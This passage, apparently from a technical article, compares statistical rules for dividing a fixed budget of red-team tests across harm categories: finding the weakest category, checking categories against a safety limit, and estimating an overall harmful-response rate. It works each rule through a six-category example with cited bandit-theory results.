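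| Category | Tests | Observed rate | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound | Index B_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 11.7 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| B | 100 | 9.0 | 10.0 | −1.0 | 19.0 | 21.8 |
| C | 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 | −5.0 | 15.0 | 25.8 |
| D | 100 | 3.0 | 10.0 | −7.0 | 13.0 | 27.8 |
| E | 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 | −8.0 | 12.0 | 28.8 |
| F | 100 | 1.0 | 10.0 | −9.0 | 11.0 | 29.8 |

A's index is B's upper bound minus A's lower bound, 19.0 − 2.5 = 16.5. This is the smallest index, so A is the provisional answer. B has the highest upper bound of the remaining categories, so it is the challenger. The next test goes to B because it has had fewer tests than A. GapE would also choose B, while UCB-E would test A, which has the highest upper bound overall.

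The rule tests B before F, although both are equally uncertain, because B's rate could plausibly be as high as 19 percent and F's only as high as 11 percent. B is therefore the greater threat to the claim that A is weakest. If the observed rates stay as they are, B's upper bound falls below 15 percent after about 278 tests in B, and C becomes the challenger. The rule would test F only after B's upper bound fell below 11 percent. That would take 2,500 tests in B and as many in A, which is more than the whole budget.

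### The error bound

The theorem for UGapE covers any tolerance ε. It limits the probability that the named category's rate is more than ε below the highest:

probability of error ≤ 2KT × exp(−2a), for any a up to (T − K)/(4H).

H is the sum of 1/max((Δ + ε)/2, ε)² over all K categories, including the weakest. When ε = 0, each term is 4/Δ², so H is four times Audibert and colleagues' H1, or about 10,930 in the example.

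The proof first assumes that every true rate stays within its bounds throughout the run. If the final answer were still wrong, each category would have had fewer than 16a/Δ² + 1 tests (for ε = 0). When a is within its limit, these counts add up to less than T, which contradicts the evaluator having run T tests. An error therefore requires at least one bound to fail. There are at most 2KT possible failures, one for each category, moment and side of the interval, and by Hoeffding's inequality each has a probability of at most exp(−2a).

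For the six categories, the largest permitted a is 0.068 and the bound on the error probability is about 31,000, which is far above 1 and therefore useless. The bound guarantees an error probability of at most 5 percent only from about 402,000 tests, compared with 24,700 for Successive Rejects. With a tolerance of 3 points, H falls to about 3,340 and the guarantee starts at about 114,000 tests. The bounds for UCB-E and GapE with ε = 0 are looser still, with exponents of (T − K)/(18 × H1) and (T − K)/(144 × H1), compared with (T − K)/(8 × H1) for UGapE. These constants come largely from the proofs and are little help in choosing between the rules.

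### The setting nobody knows

All three rules need a value for a, and in all three theorems the best value is proportional to T/H1. But H1 depends on the gaps, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing.

The table shows how GapE or UGapE would divide 3,000 tests at different settings if the observed rates equalled the true ones. The last column shows the chance that B ends with the higher observed rate, given those numbers of tests.

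| a | A and B, each | C | D | E | F | Chance that B ends above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,453 | 43 | 21 | 16 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1,235 | 213 | 128 | 103 | 85 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 817 | 441 | 344 | 307 | 275 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 598 | 496 | 455 | 436 | 418 | 4.5% |

An evaluator who underestimates H1 sets the parameter a too high. The widths then become much larger than the differences between the observed rates, and the rule moves towards equal allocation. This wastes tests but is otherwise safe. Even at a = 100, the error is slightly lower than the 6 percent of equal allocation.

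Overestimating H1 is more dangerous, but the table doesn't show this because it leaves out early bad luck. Suppose UCB-E runs with a = 0.076, a tenth of the theorem's limit. There is a 28 percent chance that A's first ten tests are all harmless, which would give A a score of √(0.076/10), or 8.7 percent. B's score never falls below its observed rate, so once that rate settles near 9 percent, the rule keeps testing B and never returns to A. With a = 0.76, the rule would abandon A this way only if its first 94 tests were all harmless, which has a probability of about 6 in a million.

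The gap-based rules are less prone to this. They keep testing the strongest challenger to B, so they stop testing A only if A's upper bound also falls below C's observed rate of about 5 percent. With a = 0.076, that takes 31 harmless tests in a row, which has a probability of about 2 percent.

Adaptive UCB-E, also by Audibert and colleagues, estimates the hardness during testing and updates the estimate at the points where Successive Rejects would drop a category. After phase k, it uses only the gaps of the k categories with the lowest observed rates, because those are already well measured. It then sets a to a constant c times T divided by the estimate. In the example, with c = 1 and accurate estimates, a is 500 for the first 1,536 tests, which amounts to equal allocation. Then a drops to about 6, and to 4.9 for the last phase. With the true hardness H1, a would be 1.1. The hardness estimate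 stays too low because it doesn't include the small gap between A and B until the budget is gone. The rule therefore explores more than it needs to, which is safer than exploring too little.

The evidence is mixed on how well these rules work when they estimate the hardness from the data. Audibert and colleagues could prove no bound for adaptive UCB-E and doubted that such a rule reaches the best rate in general, but with c = 1 it beat Successive Rejects in all their simulations, including one they had designed to make it fail. Zhu and Qiu left it out of their comparison because, in earlier tests by Karnin and colleagues, it did much worse than UCB-E with the true hardness and worse even than Sequential Halving. For GapE, Gabillon and colleagues added a margin to each estimated gap so that the hardness estimate would err on the low side. Their adaptive version matched the original on the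 simulated problems, but it still has a constant multiplier, for which they tried values from 1/8 to 2, compared with 2 to 64 for the original.

GapE-V, a version of GapE that uses the observed variances, suits low harmful-response rates. In a simulation with equal gaps and very different variances, equal allocation erred in 28 percent of runs and GapE in 25 percent. GapE-V improved accuracy by almost another 10 percent.

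An evaluator can also avoid needing H1 by borrowing from the fixed-confidence version of UGapE. This version replaces a with ½ ln(4Kt³/δ), where t is the number of tests so far and δ is the acceptable chance of error, and stops when the provisional answer's index falls below ε. For δ = 5 percent and a very small ε, it would stop on the six categories only after about 207,000 tests. An evaluator with 3,000 tests could still use its widths, which correspond to a = 15 at the end of the budget. That value would give A and B about 760 tests each, almost the same as Successive Rejects gives them.

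*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general method with a proof. The method splits the budget into equal stages and runs a fixed-confidence rule afresh in each, with an extremely strict δ in the first stage and looser ones after that. It returns the answer from the first stage to finish within its share of the budget. In theory, this increases the number of tests needed by only logarithmic factors. In the example, the paper's recommended settings give eight stages of 375 tests, and the stages don't share results. No stage could separate A from B with any useful confidence, and if none finishes, the method names an arbitrary category. In the paper's simulation with 32 options, the method beat Sequential Halving at every budget except the smallest, 1,000 pulls, but the paper describes it as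 less practical for small problems.

*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) compares adaptive rules with an ideal evaluator who uses the true rates to set the best share of tests for each category, but must still identify the weakest category from the results. With K categories, where K is at least three, every adaptive rule has some problem on which its errors shrink at a slower rate than the ideal evaluator's, by a factor of at least 1 + ln(K)/8. For six categories and a large budget, the rule therefore needs at least 22 percent more tests on its worst problem to match the ideal evaluator, however it estimates a.

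### Bayesian rules

A Bayesian rule uses a probability distribution over each category's rate. The evaluator starts with a prior, which describes what rates are plausible before any tests, and updates it to a posterior as results come in. The rule calculates the width from the posterior, so it doesn't need H1.

Russo introduced the best-known rule of this kind, top-two Thompson sampling, in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016). Each test takes up to four steps:

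1. Draw one plausible rate for every category from its posterior, and call the category with the highest draw I.
2. With probability β, test I.
3. Otherwise, repeat the draws until a different category, J, comes out highest.
4. Test J.

Ordinary Thompson sampling stops at step 1 and always tests I. Because it is a reward-seeking rule, it would hardly test anything but A once A looked weakest. The repeated draws after step 1 keep A's rivals in testing.

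In the state from the worked step, with a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, A has the highest rate in about seven out of ten draws and B in about one out of four. With β = ½, the next test has about a 49 percent chance of going to A and a 45 percent chance of going to B. The other four categories share the remaining 6 percent. Top-two sampling thus concentrates on the same pair as UGapE, but it chooses through random draws, while UGapE uses a fixed comparison.

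This adds a new setting, β. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025), the posterior converges at the best rate only if β equals the best option's ideal share of the tests, which depends on the unknown rates. In the example, that share is about 45 percent if all the variances are equal, so β = ½ is close. For twelve categories in which eleven tie for second place, it would be about 23 percent. A poor guess at β is still likely to do less harm than a poor guess at *a*, because β has to lie between 0 and 1, while the right value of *a* can differ by orders of magnitude between models.

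Russo's guarantee is also different, because it describes how quickly the posterior settles on the right answer in the long run, not the chance of error after 3,000 tests. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) lists later work that proved fixed-confidence guarantees, replaced the random draws with upper confidence bounds, and found better ways to choose between the two candidates than a coin flip with a fixed β.

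Zhu and Qiu's rule, RUE, uses upper confidence bounds but takes their width from a posterior. It treats the true rates as draws from one bell curve and estimates the curve's centre and spread from the results. It then pulls each category's estimate towards the common average, most strongly when the category has had few tests. In the worked step, A's 11.7 percent would become about 10.5 percent. A category's score is its adjusted estimate plus √(2 ln T) posterior standard deviations, and the rule has no parameters to tune.

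That is logarithmic exploration, which Audibert and colleagues had ruled out. Zhu and Qiu answer that an exponentially small error is unattainable when the gaps are small relative to the budget. By their criterion, the gaps count as small with 3,000 tests if the smallest is below 38 points, and the largest gap in the example is 11 points. The criterion comes from UCB-E's loose upper bound, so it exaggerates the problem, as the much smaller error of equal allocation shows. But Zhu and Qiu also make a version of the argument from lower bounds, and that version holds for close pairs of categories.

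In exchange, RUE has a weaker guarantee. Its bound on the average error over problems drawn from the prior shrinks only like √(K/T), ignoring logarithms, so halving the bound takes four times the tests. In simulations, RUE did better than its bound suggests. On problems with 20 options and average rates spread evenly between 0 and 50 percent, its error after 6,000 tests was lower than that of UCB-E with the true hardness (by 23 percent), Sequential Halving (24 percent) and Successive Rejects (31 percent). Top-two Thompson sampling was sometimes better and sometimes worse than RUE there.

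The bell curve doesn't fit a model with eleven safe categories and one bad one, so an evaluator should use it with care. While the bad category has few tests, the adjustment pulls its estimate towards those of the safe ones. The effect fades as results accumulate, but a small test budget may run out first.

### One test at a time or in batches

Under all these rules, the evaluator grades each response before choosing the next prompt. If a test takes 30 seconds including grading, 3,000 tests in sequence take 25 hours. With an elimination rule, all the tests between two checks of the results can run in parallel.

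An optimistic rule works poorly if the evaluator sends a batch of prompts without updating anything between them. In the worked step, all 250 prompts would go to B. A simple fix is to count each test as soon as it is sent, so that its category's width shrinks at once, and to update the observed rates when the grades arrive. UGapE would then send 135 prompts to B and 115 to A. Top-two Thompson sampling doesn't need this fix because its draws vary. On average, a batch of 250 would contain about 123 tests of A, 113 of B and 14 of the other four categories combined.

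Elimination is usually the better choice when the prompts are ready-made and the grader is automatic. In the example, a well-tuned gap-based rule has an error of about 0.7 percent, not counting early bad luck, against 1.3 or 1.4 percent for the best elimination schedules, but that small advantage depends on a setting the evaluator has to guess. Choosing one test at a time makes more sense when each test is slow and expensive, such as a long conversation led by a specialist, because waiting for a result then matters less than the cost of a wasted test.

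An evaluator can also combine the two approaches. In the example, Halve-Then-Greedy, by Li and colleagues, would run 1,745 tests in four batches and then choose the remaining 1,255 one by one. In that final stage, its original rule is to test whichever category is most likely to exceed the target. An evaluator looking for the weakest category could keep the batches and replace that rule with UGapE.

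## How much can any adaptive rule save over equal allocation?

At best, an adaptive rule does as well as an evaluator who knew from the start which two categories were in contention. In the example, this evaluator would run all 3,000 tests on A and B, 1,500 on each. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.1875/1,500), or about 0.0112, so the true gap is 2.68 standard errors and the chance of naming B is about 0.4 percent. Equal allocation errs 6 percent of the time with 3,000 tests and would need 9,000 to get down to 0.4 percent. (A rule that always names A would never err on this model, but it would fail on any model with a different weakest category, so it doesn't count.)

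The saving is therefore at most a factor of three. With K categories, the limit is K/2, because equal allocation gives the two leading categories 2/K of the budget and an adaptive rule can give them at most the whole budget. For AILuminate's 12 categories, the limit is six.

Knowing the leading pair for certain is a lot to assume. Goldberger's ideal evaluator uses the true rates only to divide the tests. If all results have the same variance, the chance of confusing A with category j shrinks exponentially in T, at a rate proportional to

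s_A × s_j / (s_A + s_j) × Δ_j²,

where s is a category's share of the tests and Δ_j is the gap between j and A. The slowest of these rates determines how fast the overall error shrinks. In the example, the best shares are about 45 percent for A, 44 for B, and 4.5, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7 for C to F. With 3,000 tests, this evaluator would name B about 0.6 percent of the time.

### When adaptive testing pays

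How much there is to gain depends on the gaps. The table changes only B's rate and keeps the budget at 3,000 tests.

| B's rate | Error with equal allocation | Error if the evaluator knows the leading pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 9% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 11% | 31% | 20% |
| 11.9% | 48% | 47% |

With B at 3 percent, A is far ahead of every other category, and any sensible rule will identify it as the weakest. Equal allocation would keep the risk of error at about 1 percent with only 1,000 tests, so the evaluator saves more by shortening the evaluation than by changing the rule.

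With B at 11.9 percent, no rule helps. Even an evaluator who tested only A and B would need about 1.1 million tests in each to reach a 1 percent risk of picking the wrong category. That mistake would also hardly matter, because the two rates differ by 0.1 percentage points.

Adaptive testing is worthwhile when a few categories lead by a moderate margin and many others are clearly safer. The simulation by Balagopalan and colleagues is an extreme case, with one rival 0.1 below the best option and 30 others 0.8 below it. There, adaptive testing can save at most a factor of 16.

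Even when A has a moderate lead, an adaptive rule can save little if all the rivals are equally close. Suppose B to F all had rates of 9 percent. The ideal evaluator would give A 31 percent of the tests and each rival 14 percent, which is not very different from equal shares. By Goldberger's formula, these shares would save only about 13 percent of the tests in the long run. With 3,000 tests, equal allocation would err about 18 percent of the time and the ideal shares about 17 percent.

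### The cost of not knowing the hardness

A rule that knows an upper bound a on H1 can keep its error to the order of exp(−T/a), leaving out constants. In *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, Carpentier and Locatelli proved that no rule can achieve exp(−T/H1) on every problem without knowing H1, though many researchers had expected that one could. Every such rule has some problem on which its error is at least of the order of exp(−T/(H1 ln K)), so it needs about ln K times as many tests on that problem as a rule that knows H1. This factor is 1.8 for six categories and 2.5 for twelve.

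The proof uses K nearly identical problems. In problem 1, category 1 has a rate of 50 percent, and every other category k has a rate lower by some distance d_k. Problem i is the same as problem 1 except that category i's rate is d_i above 50 percent, which makes i the weakest category. Only tests in category i can distinguish the two.

Suppose the results look like problem 1. The evaluator must still rule out each of the other problems. If the error on problem i is to be as small as its own hardness H1(i) promises, category i needs a number of tests proportional to

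T / (d_i² × H1(i)).

These demands add up to T × h* over all the categories, where h* is the sum of 1/(d_i² × H1(i)). If the distances grow in equal steps, h* is at least 0.3 ln K, and for six categories it is about 2.5. The budget is only T, so at least one category gets at most 1/h* of the tests it needs, and the rule makes too many errors on the problem in which that category is the weakest.

The conflict arises because the problems differ in hardness. A category far below 50 percent in problem 1 is far above 50 percent in its own problem. This makes its own problem easy, and a rule must have a very small error on easy problems to meet the benchmark. When Carpentier and Locatelli chose distances that made all K problems about equally hard, their method did not show that extra tests were needed. They left open whether a rule could avoid extra tests on such problems.

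The theorem is not useful for estimating the size of the error in a real evaluation. For problems as hard as the example, it applies only to budgets of about 41,500 tests or more. Its exponent also contains a constant of 400, so its lower bound on the error at that budget is smaller than 10^−2000.

### No rule is best on every problem

Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, asked whether one rule could match the best fixed split of the tests on every problem. With two Gaussian arms of known variance, one rule can, because the best split depends only on the variances. With two yes-or-no arms, the best split depends on the unknown rates, and Degenne proved that every rule does worse than the best split on at least one problem. In the worst case, the best possible rule needs between one and two times as many tests as the best split. The lower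 end of this range is hard to raise, and the proof shows a shortfall only for problems in which at least one rate is below about one in a billion.

For A and B, an even split is almost optimal. The error shrinks fastest when A gets about 51 percent of the tests, and splitting them evenly reduces that rate by less than a tenth of a percent.

Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) proved a stronger result in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*. With two arms, yes-or-no outcomes and a large budget, any rule that beats equal allocation on some pairs of rates must do worse on others.

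Their argument has two steps. First, a rule that never loses to equal allocation must divide the tests evenly when the two rates are almost the same, because for any uneven division they could construct a problem on which the rule loses. Second, the most likely way to confuse two categories is for both observed rates to drift to about the same value between the true rates. The rule then divides the tests evenly, so it makes the mistake as often as equal allocation does. An adaptive evaluator can save tests by dropping C to F, but not by adjusting the balance between A and B as results arrive.

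With three or more arms, an adaptive rule can beat equal allocation on every problem, but Successive Rejects, a popular rule, does not. Wang and colleagues worked out its exact long-run error rate and found that it needs about 1 percent more tests than equal allocation when the rates are 50, 30 and 30 percent. Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, then proved that some elimination schedules beat equal allocation on every problem with at least three Gaussian arms of equal variance. Both results apply to large budgets.

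Their simplest schedule divides K/(2(K − 1)) of the budget equally among all the arms, drops the worst one, and divides the rest among the others. With six categories and 3,000 tests, each category gets 300 tests, one is eliminated, and the remaining five get 240 more each. The shorter first stage is safe because A would drop out only if it fell below all five rivals. But A and B end up with only 540 tests each, so the schedule gives up most of the possible saving in exchange for its guarantee, and the chance of naming B falls only from 6 to about 5.4 percent.

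The standard version of Successive Rejects has no such guarantee. If five rivals tie for second place, it needs 17 percent more tests than equal allocation to reach the same error rate in the long run, because it risks dropping A at the first elimination. With 3,000 tests and all five rivals at 9 percent, however, it drops A at that point only about 1.5 percent of the time, while equal allocation errs 18 percent of the time overall. The mistake that determines the long-run ranking is comparatively rare at this budget, so the ranking is a poor guide to which rule would do better.

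Even the best schedule cannot always match Goldberger's ideal evaluator. The figure of 22 percent more tests for six categories comes from a simplified form of Goldberger's bound. The full form sums 1/(1 + √(j − 1))² over j from 3 to K, which gives 51 percent for six categories and 91 percent for twelve. The proof relies on gaps that are each many times larger than the one before. For yes-or-no tests, it then shrinks all the gaps until the rates are almost identical. No rule could solve such a problem with a few thousand tests.

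### Why fixed confidence is different

When the evaluator can keep testing until the evidence is strong enough, a single rule is best on every problem in the long run. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, introduced this rule, Track-and-Stop. As *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021) sets it out, it starts by testing every category once. After that, the evaluator repeats these steps:

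1. Treat the observed rates as the true ones and compute the ideal shares.
2. Test the category that is furthest behind its share so far, with an occasional forced test of any category that has had very few.
3. Stop once the results fit the current leader being weakest so much better than any alternative that the risk of error is below δ.

As δ approaches zero, the average number of tests approaches a constant times ln(1/δ), and no rule that keeps its chance of error below δ on every problem can have a smaller constant. For the six categories the constant is about 920, so the formula gives about 2,800 tests for a 5 percent chance of error and 4,200 for 1 percent. A real run would need more tests, because the formula leaves out extra testing that matters at these error levels.

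The same tracking doesn't give the best possible error under a fixed budget. Goldberger points out that several fixed-budget rules have shares that converge to the ideal ones, but this doesn't guarantee the ideal error rate. With fixed confidence, an evaluator who gets misleading early results can keep testing until later results outweigh them, and such starts are too rare to change the average number of tests much. With a fixed budget, almost all errors come from these rare runs, because the rule has calculated its shares from misleading rates and has no tests left to correct them.

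The staged method of Balagopalan and colleagues, FC2FB ("fixed confidence to fixed budget"), nevertheless limits the extra tests that a fixed budget requires to logarithmic factors. It builds on the case where an evaluator knows that a fixed-confidence rule almost always stops within M × ln(1/δ) tests. The evaluator could then choose δ so that this number equals the budget, and the rule would finish within the budget and give the right answer, except with a probability of at most 2δ.

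The evaluator doesn't know M, because M depends on the gaps, so FC2FB tries a different value of δ in each of several stages. With the recommended settings, the example has eight stages, and δ rises from e^−128 through e^−64 and e^−32 up to e^−1, or 37 percent. Each stage needs half as many tests as the one before, so if the budget is large enough, some stage uses a δ close to the strictest its tests allow. The logarithmic overhead comes from the number of stages, which grows only with the logarithm of the budget.

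The proof requires a fixed-confidence rule with a finite-sample guarantee on its stopping time. Track-and-Stop has only a long-run guarantee, so an evaluator can run it inside FC2FB, but the theorem does not cover it. A rule with a finite-sample guarantee at only one sufficiently small δ qualifies if the evaluator runs many independent copies in parallel, waits for about half to stop, and takes a majority vote.

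Logarithmic factors and constants are decisive with a few thousand tests. Even if a rule reached the ideal constant of 920 with no other overhead, the theorem for FC2FB would apply to the example only with at least about 10,500 tests, and guaranteeing an error of at most 5 percent would take about 230,000. This result doesn't contradict Degenne's or Goldberger's, because those concern exact rates and the FC2FB result ignores logarithmic factors.

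### How much a better rule could still save

For an evaluator with six categories, the gap between existing rules and the ceiling is a better guide to possible savings than the long-run theorems. At the ceiling, an evaluator who knows that A and B are the leading pair needs 3,000 tests, 1,500 in each, to bring the chance of naming B down to 0.4 percent. The H1-balanced schedule would need about 4,300 tests to put 1,500 in each of A and B, and equal allocation would need 9,000. Switching from equal allocation to a good elimination schedule therefore saves about 4,700 tests, and a perfect rule could save at most another 1,300.

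## What if the aim is a safety limit or an overall rate instead of the weakest category?

A rule that is good at finding the weakest category can be bad at answering other questions about the same model. Suppose the developer sets a limit of 4 percent harmful responses per category. The categories hardest to judge against that limit are then C, at 5 percent, and D, at 3 percent, but the elimination rules drop both early. The table shows how an evaluator who already knew the six rates would divide the tests for five questions. The first two rows treat all results as equally variable.

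| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which category is the weakest? | 45% | 44% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Which categories exceed 4 percent? | 0.6% | 1.7% | 41% | 41% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Does any category exceed 4 percent? | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does any category exceed 15 percent? | 70% | 16% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| What is the average rate, with equal weights? | 26% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 8.0% |

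### Which categories exceed the limit?

The thresholding bandit problem is to sort options into those above and those below a fixed limit. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) compare this to an exam, and finding the best arm to a contest. A candidate's exam result doesn't depend on how the others do, so what matters is each category's distance from the limit, not from A.

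With a limit of 4 percent, those distances are 8 points for A, 5 for B, 1 for C and D, 2 for E and 3 for F. The chance that a category's observed rate falls on the wrong side of the limit shrinks exponentially in n × d², where n is its number of tests and d its distance. To minimize the largest of these chances, the evaluator should make n × d² equal across categories, which means making n proportional to 1/d². With d as a decimal, 1/d² is 10,000 for C and D and 156 for A. Out of 3,000 tests, C and D get about 1,241 each and A gets 19.

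The evaluator doesn't know the distances, so Locatelli and colleagues' rule, APT (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding), estimates them during testing:

1. Test every category once.
2. For each category, multiply √n by the distance between its observed rate and the limit.
3. Test the category with the smallest product, then return to step 2.
4. When the tests run out, report every category whose observed rate is at or above the limit.

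APT has no parameter to tune and can be run without knowing the budget. Locatelli and colleagues proved that its error shrinks like exp(−cT/H), where H is now the sum of 1/d² over all categories and c is a constant, and that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant in the exponent. In the search for the weakest category, not knowing the hardness can shrink the exponent by a factor of ln K, because the problems a rule must tell apart differ in hardness. This doesn't happen with a limit, because moving a category to the same distance on the other side of the limit changes the right answer but leaves H unchanged. Locatelli and colleagues also showed that the factor disappears from the search for the weakest category if the evaluator knows the highest rate in advance and uses it as the limit.

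In the example, H is about 24,200, which is 15 times H1. Sorting all six categories is therefore much harder than finding the weakest one, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 5 percent only with about 4.7 million tests or more.

A more practical problem is that APT can misplace a category with a low rate because of one early harmful response. If one of D's first three tests produces a harmful response, D's observed rate is at least 33 percent and its product is at least 0.51. The other categories reach only about 0.46 by the end of the budget, so APT never tests D again and reports it as above the limit. This happens in about 9 percent of runs. The risk is similar for E and F, and APT misplaces at least one of the three in this way in roughly one run in five. That would cancel its advantage over equal allocation, which misplaces at least one category in about 23 percent of runs.

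Locatelli and colleagues' simulations could not have shown this because they used ten options, 500 pulls and a limit of 50 percent, a setting in which one early result cannot be decisive. APT did better there than random allocation and an elimination rule, and only an optimistic rule given the problem's true hardness could beat it.

The remedy is to start with more than one test per category. If each category started with 100 tests, D would be abandoned on the wrong side of the limit only if at least nine of its responses were harmful, which has a probability of about 0.3 percent. C and D would still get nearly 1,190 tests each, and the chance of misplacing any category would fall to about 10 percent.

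APT also ignores variance. C's results vary more than D's, so if the variances are known, C should get about 54 percent of the tests and D about 33 percent. *Asynchronous Parallel Empirical Variance Guided Algorithms for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2017) proposes rules that use the observed variances. APT is also a poor fit for an evaluator who wants to stop at a chosen confidence level, because *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (2017) found that it performed poorly when crudely adapted to that purpose.

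Often the evaluator doesn't mind misclassifying categories very close to the limit. APT allows for this by adding a tolerance ε to every distance in step 2. If mistakes within 1.5 points of the limit don't matter, APT can put C and D on either side, and H drops to about 4,860.

Using the wrong rule for this question makes errors more likely. If the evaluator ran the H1-balanced elimination schedule and then compared the results with the 4 percent limit, C and D would each have an 18 or 19 percent chance of being placed on the wrong side of it. With equal allocation, the chances are 15 percent for C and 9 or 10 percent for D.

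### Does any category exceed the limit?

A release decision may depend only on whether any category is over the limit. That is easier to determine than which category is weakest. One category clearly over the limit is enough to answer yes, but answering no requires evidence that every category is within it.

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, worked out how many tests each answer takes. They studied whether the lowest average falls below a limit, and everything here is the mirror image, for the highest average. The amount that one test reveals about whether a category with rate p is on the other side of a limit q is

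d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A rule that keeps its chance of error to at most 5 percent on every problem needs an average of at least 2.65/d tests to establish that some category exceeds the limit, where d is calculated for the highest rate. With a 4 percent limit, this minimum is about 48 tests, all in A. To establish that no category exceeds the limit, the rule needs an average of at least the sum of 2.65/d over all the categories. With a 15 percent limit, which none of the six exceeds, this minimum is about 1,000 tests, about 700 of them in A because its rate is closest to the limit.

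The evaluator doesn't know in advance whether any category is over the limit, and each of the obvious rules suits only one of the two cases. Ordinary Thompson sampling soon tests A almost exclusively, which is ideal if A is over the limit but leaves the other categories under-tested if they all have to be cleared. Always testing the category with the highest upper confidence bound clears them efficiently, but wastes tests on B to F when A is over the limit.

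Kaufmann and colleagues' solution is Murphy sampling, which they named after Murphy's law because it always assumes the worst:

1. Draw a plausible rate for every category from its posterior.
2. If no draw exceeds the limit, discard them all and draw again.
3. Test the category with the highest draw.

When A really is over the limit, step 2 soon makes no difference, because almost every set of draws has A above the limit. The rule then behaves like Thompson sampling. When every category is below the limit, step 2 keeps only rare sets of draws, usually with a single category above the limit. The rule therefore tests whichever category is most plausibly above the limit. Each harmless response makes that less plausible, so the tests move on to the next most plausible category. In both cases, the shares of tests converge to the ideal ones in the long run.

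In simulations where results followed a bell curve, Murphy sampling needed fewer tests than the confidence-bound rule when some options were over the limit, and about as many when none were. Ordinary Thompson sampling did very badly when no option was over the limit.

A separate stopping rule decides when the evidence is strong enough, and it requires far more tests than the theoretical minimum. With a 5 percent chance of error and observed rates equal to the true ones, the simplest version would confirm that A exceeds 4 percent after about 360 tests of A. Confirming that A is below 15 percent would take nearly 5,000, which is more than the whole budget. The rule made no errors in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, so the evaluator runs more tests than the chosen error rate requires. A refined version stops earlier by pooling the results of several suspicious categories. If the average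 rate across A, B and C is clearly above the limit, at least one of them must be above it.

*A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) frames the question in terms of the highest average and uses two limits instead of one. The evaluation must raise an alarm if any category's average is at or above the upper limit, and must not raise one if all the averages are below the lower limit. If the highest average lies in between, either answer is acceptable. With a single limit, a category exactly at that limit could keep the evaluation going indefinitely.

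Their stopping rule also allocates the permitted error differently for yes and no. A false alarm could come from any of the six categories, so each gets only a sixth of the permitted error. But the rule misses a bad category only if it wrongly clears that category, so it can use the full permitted error when clearing each one. In simulations, it finished testing options midway between the two limits about twice as fast as the usual confidence bounds did.

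### What is the average rate?

Some evaluations report one overall rate. A Chinese technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, defines a "sampling qualified rate" as the percentage of samples free of all 31 safety risks it lists.

When the evaluator samples each category separately, the overall rate is the sum of w × p over the categories, where w is a category's weight, such as its share of real requests. The variance of the estimate is the sum of w²σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of one test, √(p(1 − p)). One more test in a category lowers this variance by

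w²σ² / (n(n + 1)).

If this reduction is larger in one category than in another, the evaluator gains by moving a test to the category with the larger reduction. The division is best when the reductions are about equal, which means that n is proportional to w × σ. This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

With equal weights, the six categories get about 787, 693, 528, 413, 339 and 241 of the 3,000 tests. The average rate is 5.33 percent, and its standard error is 0.38 points, compared with 0.40 under equal allocation. Equal allocation would need about 3,440 tests to match that precision. The gain is small because standard deviations differ much less than rates. A's rate is twelve times F's, but its standard deviation is only about three times as large.

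The 1/d² split for sorting categories at the 4 percent limit would be a poor choice for estimating the average. It assigns so few tests to A and B that the standard error would be 1.4 points.

A category's weight can affect how many tests it gets more than its rate does. If half of all real requests fell in F, the safest category, and a tenth in each of the others, F would get about 910 tests and A fewer than 600. F would get the most tests because it contributes most to the uncertainty in the overall rate.

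Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which the evaluator has to estimate during testing. Using early estimates directly is dangerous when harm rates are low. There is a 90 percent chance that ten tests in F will all be harmless, which gives an estimated standard deviation of zero, and a rule that uses this estimate never tests F again.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) avoids this with a form of Thompson sampling. After at least two tests per category, the rule draws a plausible variance for each category from a posterior. It then calculates how much one more test in each category would reduce the overall variance if the draws were true, and tests the category with the largest reduction. A category with few tests has a wide posterior, so its drawn variance is occasionally high and it gets another test. If tests in one category cost more, the rule divides the reduction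 by the cost, so a category whose tests cost four times as much gets half as many as it otherwise would.

Their experiment most similar to red-teaming uses five groups with error rates from 2 to 35 percent and budgets from 100 to 2,000 tests. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of Neyman allocation with known variances.

| Method | Simulated groups | Online comments |
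|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then plug-in estimates | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Plug-in estimates throughout | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

The second experiment estimated how often a text classifier mislabels online comments, with comments grouped by the classifier's confidence. Of 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation assigned 703 to the lowest-confidence group, TS-Neyman assigned 695, and the rule that used plug-in estimates throughout assigned 1,506.

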